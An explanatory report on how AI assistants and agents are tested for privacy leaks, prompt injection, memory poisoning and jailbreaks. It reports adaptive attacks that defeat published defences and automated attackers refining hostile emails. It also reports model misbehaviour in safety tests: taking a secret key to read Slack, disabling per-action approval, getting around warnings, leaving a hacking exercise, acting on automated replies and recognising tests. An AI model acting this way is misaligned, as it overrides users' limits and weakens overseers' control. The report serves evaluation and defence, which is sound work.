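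*MemHarmBench* (2026) likewise separates three stages, in which the assistant is exposed to a planted instruction, stores it and later uses it, so developers can see which stage a defence improves. Another set of runs could fill the memory with facts about a different user, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with profiles. If the assistant still becomes less accurate, the extra text may be distracting it regardless of content.

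### Safety and usefulness together

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured completeness alongside violations because an assistant that writes no emails leaks nothing and would otherwise get a perfect score. Averaging the two rates does not solve the problem, since an assistant that does nothing would be 100% safe and 0% useful, for an average of 50%.

A better summary is the share of tasks that the assistant completes without a violation, which is zero for an assistant that does nothing. The developer has to count this directly, because it cannot be calculated from the separate rates of completion and violation. If 80% of emails are useful and 80% are safe, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

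Tests of defences also need to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. One, a filter called PIGuard, blocked every attack in a fixed set. But PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed by a quarter to a half.

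The same experiment shows why results with a defence need to be compared with results without one. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence would have looked excellent on that model.

### What the number of attempts hides

Gray Swan's attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be

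1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

But scenarios differ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the chance of success per attempt in one scenario and E is the average over scenarios:

success within k attempts = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

Very different sets of scenarios can produce the same 8.5%:

| Scenarios | Average per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
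| All equally vulnerable | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| One in ten has an 11.9% chance per attempt, the rest none | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 8.5% always fail, the rest never | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The lowest average success rate per attempt that fits the result is therefore 0.6%, and the highest is 8.5%. In the first row, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in every scenario. In the last row, more attempts gain nothing, so the developer can concentrate on a few weak scenarios. Publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI's chart does for 1, 10 and 15, helps readers tell these cases apart, though success counts for each scenario would help more.

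Real data fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help it should refuse. For any single item, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this probability over all items could fall much more slowly, because some items had very low success rates and needed far more attempts than the rest.

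Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse the result of a comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on the model Vicuna-7B. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and the second could collect only one. When both could collect five, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the first method from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

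### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how a defence handles attacks that were not tailored to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adapted ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they tried.

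Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and sometimes access to the model's internals, so their success rates do not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether each attempt had worked and revised its text six times. The table gives this attacker's success rates against agents running GPT-4o-mini.

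| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three are filters that look for suspicious text. DRIFT restricts what the agent may do. It resisted attacks better than the filters, but it lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard and other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

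The result also depends on how fully the user specifies the task. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had spelled out the whole task, but in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document, such as an online to-do list. A test that used only precise requests would therefore underestimate the risk to people who delegate freely.

A failed attack is less informative than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence against an adaptive attacker, but the attacker never received a signal it could learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. A low success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when the same attacker has broken similar defences with the same number of attempts.

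### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. Recent models resist the attacks in those tests, but this doesn't mean they resist prompt injection in general, as Gray Swan's 8.5% result for Astra shows.

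Saturation also weakens a with-and-without comparison. If the email assistant passes every injection test both with and without memory, memory may be harmless or the attacks may be too easy. A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set of 300 independent tests.

Developers can still use a retired test to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. For new tests, they can use an attacker that had no part in training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from such an attacker, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognising a familiar style.

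### Who decides what was appropriate

A leak rate depends on who decides what counts as a leak, and in CIMemories that was GPT-5. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that one profile can require over 9,000 labels, and that earlier studies found models to be about as cautious as people, or more so. But GPT-5 labeled the data in three roles and can make the same mistake in all of them, so its labels don't represent three kinds of people. For CI-Bench, Cheng and colleagues had some of the paper's authors discuss and label the cases, so the labels came from people, but from a small group who worked together.

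*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Each rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received a person's ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers varied seven details across the scenarios. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, ratings were 4.2 points lower when the person had not been informed than when they had been asked for consent. Ratings were 2.0 points lower when the conversations still contained identifying details, and 1.4 points lower when they were not anonymised.

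Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, nor did whether the purpose was research or advertising. Contextual integrity implies that both should matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats. The survey does not refute the labels in CIMemories, because its scenarios involved handing conversations to organisations, which differs from writing a letter the tenant has asked for. It shows that developers should check such labels against people's judgements instead of deriving them from theory.

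The average rating was 37.6, with a standard deviation of 31.3, so ratings varied far more than any of the seven details could explain. Survey questions also need to specify whether they are about the assistant or the company behind it, since the people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* judged the two differently.

Information about other people raises a further difficulty. If the rent is late because the flatmate Sam has lost a job, the tenant may be happy for the assistant to say so, but Sam may not be. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 scenarios of this kind, involving, for example, group photos and shared calendars. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below about 74% when they had to name the people other than the main subject.

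The two largest Qwen models judged whether sharing was appropriate with 91% to 96% accuracy, but, as in PrivacyLens, the correct answer was always "no". In a repeat with 17 new scenarios, the smallest Qwen model scored 100% on this question, even though it never recognised that the information belonged to several people. A better test would add matching cases in which sharing is appropriate, for example because Sam has agreed to it. Hussain and colleagues also did not have people check their scenarios on a large scale.

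When people disagree about a case, test designers can leave it out, as CIMemories does, but the test then misses the decisions that require the most judgement. They can instead keep the case and label it by majority vote, but a 51–49 split then counts the same as a unanimous verdict.

Recording what share of people object to each disclosure would be more informative. Suppose 95% would object to telling the landlord about the depression, 50% about a job search and 5% about the salary. If a letter's score is the sum of these shares, one that mentions the salary and the job search would score 0.55, and one that mentions the salary and the depression would score 1.00. A developer could report this score next to the rate of disclosures that nearly everyone rejects. For the job search, where people are evenly split, an assistant could also earn full credit by asking the tenant whether to mention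 it, as long as the test counts its questions and penalises needless ones.

### How far to trust a model judge

Even with agreed labels, researchers usually rely on a program to decide which of thousands of responses break the rules, and the choice of program can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into a less common language. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successful, while a language model that judged the content counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses the researchers read, the tested model had just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. Gringras found that a similar keyword program would have changed four of five additional findings, in some cases reversing them.

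Language models are better judges, but their agreement with people is easy to overrate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 cases. If only 5% of responses were unsafe, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 95% of the time. A developer should therefore report two figures, the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches (d) and the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags (f). These also allow a correction:

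true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of improper emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 14% of emails with memory and 8% without, the true rates are about 10.6% and 3.5%. Memory has therefore tripled the true rate, although the flagged rate rose by only 75%. This correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. A judge that sees the retrieved memories might make more false accusations, because it has more material in which to find an apparent leak.

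Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge's errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of harmless responses, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once in 15 attempts in about 14% of scenarios.

Using two model judges reveals some of the uncertainty in grading. In IDP-Bench, the two judges disagreed on 13.4% of answers to an open question about what a disclosure would reveal, but on only 2.4% of answers about whether sharing was appropriate. Judges can also agree and be wrong, since models with similar training can make the same mistake. People should therefore check a sample of the cases where the judges agree as well as those where they differ.

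Software can detect some violations without a judge. To test agents that work on a user's computer, Al-Tawaha and colleagues placed unique strings of characters in files that hold passwords, then used software to search the agent's answers, the files it wrote and its tool calls for those strings. The email assistant's test could do the same with an invented account number, although a search for exact text would miss a diagnosis that the assistant had reworded.

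## How developers and regulators assess additions before release

Three OpenAI launches between January 2025 and September 2026 show how safety tests have informed the company's decisions to release a new assistant feature, release it with restrictions or hold it back. In the latest launch, OpenAI put a model it had already tested into a new harness, so most of the new tests concern the harness.

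### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

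OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking similar steps. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The company estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also usually refused banking transactions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as email when the user stopped watching.

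OpenAI tested resistance to injected instructions with 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The unprotected model was susceptible in 62% of them and the final model in 23%. A separate program monitored the screen for injections. It caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After testers found new attacks in one session, the company raised the program's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. A filter's score can therefore depend heavily on whether its developers have already seen the attacks.

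Operator's outside testers had to avoid causing real harm, so OpenAI warned that they might have missed the worst cases. The company released Operator to a small group of users first.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, adding a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The table, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), shows the share of attacks on the visual browser that each model resisted without the product's other safeguards.

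| Attack | Operator (o3 version) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 89% | 95% |
| Sending out data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Fetching private data and then sending it out | 75% | 67% |

The new agent had more tools but was slightly worse at resisting the attacks aimed at private data, failing a third of the tests in which an attacker told it to fetch such data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's memory off for the agent at launch because attackers might use injected instructions to extract what the memory held. It also limited what the terminal could request from the internet. The card does not attribute the decision about memory to these test results, but they help to explain it, since a successful attack can expose less when the agent has access to less private data.

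Users could still connect their email and files, and for these the company relied partly on the agent asking for confirmation before it acted. The agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required confirmation, and before at least 99.9% of payments, high-stakes messages and changes to file permissions. Staff also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might easily share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight.

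### A tested model in a new harness

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that stay active between requests. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released on 3 September. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It can take on recurring work, follow up by text message, email or Slack, and hand parts of a job to other agents. A new time budget setting guides how long it works.

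An appendix to Astra's system card focuses on what this harness changes. A dot reads more outside text than an agent that waits for requests. Its tasks also last longer, so the user's permission may change before a task ends.

To see whether persistence alone makes the model behave worse, OpenAI repeated several older tests with a deadline, a clock and a tool for waiting. The clock was simulated, so the deadline could be a year away. The table compares the results with those at maximum reasoning effort.

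| Failure | Maximum effort | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Did not disclose that search was unavailable | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

A longer deadline did not make either failure more common. When the search tool was missing, failure rates were higher than at maximum effort for every time budget, even the shortest, so extra time does not seem to be the cause. In a related test, Astra never completed an action that a second model had blocked, whatever the time budget.

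Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks when it had the one-year deadline, so OpenAI cautions that it may have ignored warnings less often only because it tried less. A distant deadline also differs from a year of use, in which an agent would accumulate emails, half-finished jobs and old instructions.

One result improved in the new dots harness. In the test with a message board full of improper requests, Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs in the Codex harness and in none in the dots harness. Under their confirmation policy, dots should avoid agents outside their own system unless the user asks for contact, which may explain the difference.

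OpenAI also ran a harder version of its simulated workplaces, using the cases most likely to go wrong. The rate of severe misaligned outcomes was 0.84% with dots and slightly higher with Codex. Dots had a different harness from Codex and also had their own confirmation policy, which their harness gave a higher priority. The comparison suggests that the finished product is about as safe as Codex on these tasks, but it cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the policy.

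### Sixteen thousand hostile emails

The largest new test checked whether a stream of malicious emails could lead a dot to disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to write emails from realistic senders. GPT-Red had details of the dot's task, tools and confirmation policy, which would help it write requests that looked legitimate.

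In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks were scored as successful. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots often flagged suspicious requests, did not take risky actions, and informed or consulted the user.

In another version, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email. After each attempt, it saw the dot's reply and which tools the dot had called, then rewrote the email and sent it to another dot that had not received the earlier ones. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains, and again none was scored as a success.

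Human testers worked across email, calendars, shopping and business software, impersonating coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and generally did not send data to outside addresses. But the testers found problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation.

OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and repeated selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios, but some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. The company considered the release appropriate because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. They were also often hard to reproduce.

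The contrast between people and GPT-Red is surprising because GPT-Red did far better in an earlier comparison. OpenAI reports that, against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. One likely reason for the reversal is that the automated tests of dots used only email, while people could combine several apps and choose the user's request. Astra's training against GPT-Red may also have contributed.

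OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. The leadership and the group both relied on an internal report. OpenAI published a summary of the report that leaves out details useful to attackers.

### What zero failures can establish

Even a clean result leaves room for some failures, and the number of trials determines how much. If the trials are independent, the usual upper limit is the highest failure probability p that would still give no failures in n trials 5% of the time:

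p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is large. For 16,600 independent emails, the limit is 0.018%, or about one in 5,500. For 100 independent runs, it is 3.0%.

The emails in one run are probably not independent, because they all reach the same dot. A dot that has already spotted ten scams may treat the eleventh with more suspicion than a fresh dot would. A dot that has misread its confirmation policy might accept one bad request after another.

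Suppose a flaw appears in 2% of runs and lets most of the attacks in those runs succeed. The chance of missing it in 100 runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The average success rate per email would be close to 2%, a hundred times the limit calculated from 16,600 independent emails. It is therefore safer to conclude that no more than about 3% of runs like these would contain a successful attack. If a million users each received a similar batch of emails, up to about 30,000 of them could still suffer a successful attack within that limit.

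The same formula applies to other clean results.

| Test | Failures | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, tasks that risk sharing sensitive data | 0 of 8 | 31% |
| Dots, explicit changes of permission | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Dots, runs with 166 attack emails | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Dots, misleading prompts to act | 0 of 151 | 2.0% |
| Dots, refined attack emails, if independent | 0 of 2,638 | 0.11% |
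| Dots, attack emails, if independent | 0 of 16,600 | 0.018% |

The true rates may be much lower than these limits, which are not estimates. Tests of only eight or 17 cases can rule out very little.

The calculation also assumes that the scoring detects every successful attack. If it detected only half, the limit for whole runs would double to about 6%. The limit applies only to attacks like those tested. OpenAI does not report how a weaker agent responded to the same emails, which would have shown how difficult they were to resist.

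Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract its secrets. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and again none worked. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 0.05% per attempt.

However, they all targeted one assistant, whose prompt told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. An assistant that pays invoices and arranges meetings has to act on some emails, so its developer cannot restrict it as much. Attackers also hijacked the same model far more easily in Anthropic's tests of a graphical interface.

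Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1 are more informative than a test in which no attack succeeds, because the attacker often succeeded and the results show how much the safeguards helped. A company that records no successful attacks could provide similar information by running the same attacks against an older model or with the safeguards switched off.

### Permissions that change during the work

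Suppose the tenant asks a dot to negotiate a later rent date with the landlord, then withdraws permission after the first email. A short task would be over by then, but the dot may still have several messages to send.

OpenAI tested this with 49 episodes, each a single task in which something changed partway through, such as the scope of the dot's permission. Dots passed 45 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. They passed 28 of the other 32 (87.5%). The company says the four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do. With so few episodes, the overall failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

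Another test examined ambiguous boundaries over a longer period. A dot received an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same environment. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. The dot had to infer these changes from business records, earlier decisions, common sense and its confirmation policy.

No severe breach or leak occurred, but dots exceeded the intended scope in less serious ways, for example by editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The scoring flagged 8.6% of the samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten.

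Some increase is expected, because a longer sequence offers more chances to fail. The sequences contained seven and 12 tasks, including the first and last. If a violation were equally likely in every task, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over 12. The observed 19.7% is higher, which suggests that dots may become less reliable as earlier tasks accumulate, although the gap could partly be chance. When OpenAI also set an explicit reasoning budget, results improved only for the longer sequences.

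OpenAI grades a violation as moderate when it has limited consequences that a reasonable user might not strongly object to, and gives carried-over information as an example. Carrying a meeting time into another task may fit that description, but carrying the diagnosis from a message to the doctor into a letter to the landlord would not, even though both are the same kind of mistake. Readers would therefore learn more from this test if they knew which facts the dots carried over and who received them.

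Dots also receive prompts that encourage them to act without a request. In 151 tasks, OpenAI supplied misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions. According to the scoring, dots checked the evidence and stayed within their authority in every task.

### Checks outside the agent

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for dots in advance, and a separate check that takes place before a dot acts. That check still has to detect when an action goes beyond the user's preferences.

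The appendix describes a test of one such checker, Auto-review, which uses a second model that can block a proposed action. OpenAI took records of dots that its employees had used and had Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of the user's message that gave permission. This produced 30 cases in each of six categories, including improper disclosure, unapproved spending and unclear authorisation.

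OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review would block ordinary work. After OpenAI added instructions specific to dots, Auto-review generally performed well, but somewhat less well when it was unclear what the user had authorised. The dots also had trouble in those cases, so the two safeguards may fail together.

### Ordinary work and outside testers

Before launching Astra, OpenAI estimated how often it would misbehave in ordinary work, using 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. It kept the earlier conversation from each task and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn. A language model simulated the tool results, and a monitor checked the new turns for misbehaviour.

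The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600. In one example, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it set up a recurring helper with more permissions than the job needed and switched off per-action approval. Such a mistake would be particularly harmful in an always-on agent, because the helper keeps running.

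The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who may write different requests from ordinary users and work in better-controlled systems. Anthropic's review of real staff sessions with Mythos 5 has the same limitation. It avoids simulated tools, but developers can do such a review only after giving the model to staff.

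A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The possibility of being tested came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where it came up for either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in its reasoning does not explain its advantage. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI systems, found test awareness in 41.1% to 50.6% of Astra's samples. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

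The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

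The institute also found that Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some it had identified as automated in its reasoning. A test of a confirmation policy should therefore check both that the agent asks and that it waits for a real answer. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would act the same way in a real one.

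### What the published tests leave out

The most detailed memory tests that OpenAI describes measure how useful the memory is. In June 2026, the company introduced a new version of ChatGPT's memory, in which a background process draws on many past conversations and revises what it has stored. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the assistant should recall useful facts, follow the user's preferences and keep its information current. If a user mentions a July trip to Singapore, for example, the memory should later record that the trip has happened, and the assistant should stop recommending restaurants there.

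The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's recall score rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. By the last measure, the assistant still gives outdated or otherwise wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions that depend on the passage of time.

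None of these three tests is designed to detect when a model uses a memory where it does not belong. In PersistBench, Gemini 3 Flash used helpful memories well but often brought in irrelevant ones. A model like that could score very well on recall and preferences and still annoy its user or disclose too much. Users can correct ChatGPT's memory summary and say which topics it should bring up, but they first have to notice the problem.

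The table compares the failures described in earlier sections with the tests in the memory announcement, the dots appendix and the main part of Astra's system card discussed here. OpenAI may well run other tests, so the last column describes gaps only in these ones.

| Failure | What OpenAI measured | What these tests do not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that documents do not support | Factual errors on conversations in which users had reported errors | Whether a cited document supports the claim |
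| Missing or outdated memories | Recall, preferences and changes over time | How often a tentative remark becomes a stored fact |
| Overused memories | – | Irrelevant use, and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs |
| Private facts in the wrong setting | Improper disclosure in workplace tasks, and information carried between tasks | What share of a user's private facts leaks over many messages |
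| Injected instructions | Attack emails, fixed attacks and human testing | Automated attacks that combine several apps |
| Poisoned memory | – | Whether a planted entry is saved and later acted on |
| False reports | A missing search tool, and misleading reports on coding tasks | Tools that report success but return nothing usable |
| Actions without permission | Workplace tasks, changing permissions and chains of tasks | Whether users read what they approve |

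The gap in tests of false reports matters because false signals of success, which caused most of the fabrication in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, are harder to notice than a missing tool. The email tests have a similar gap for memory. They counted actions such as forwarding mail or diverting a payment, so a dot that saved a false address for a colleague would have passed unless it used the address before the run ended.

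Several of these gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers have already built tests such as CIMemories for disclosure and MemoryDojo for planted entries, which developers would need to adapt to their own products.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The law requires some assessments before release but rarely specifies which tests a developer must run. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

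In the assessment, the organisation must describe the planned use and its purpose, judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

Persistent memory is likely to need such an assessment, because it can carry health information from one conversation into many others. Connecting an assistant to email may also require one, since the inbox contains information about people who never agreed to use the assistant. But the regulation sets no maximum leak rate. Organisations also do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders usually cannot tell what a company tested.

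The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

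These duties concern the model and large-scale harm. A developer could fulfil them without measuring how often its assistant reveals a diagnosis to a landlord. Such disclosures fall mainly under data protection law.

A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's binding requirements. The code treats access to additional tools as one of the changes that can require a developer to update its safety report on a model. Under that approach, a developer that puts an existing model into an always-on agent should consider whether its earlier risk assessment still holds, even if it has not retrained the model.

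Other guidance has no legal force of its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. They help organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the main risks in applications built on language models, and in December 2025 it added a list for agents. The lists include prompt injection, agents with more permissions than they need, and poisoned memory. A developer can use them to check that its tests cover known kinds of failure, but they give no failure rate at which a product is safe enough to release.
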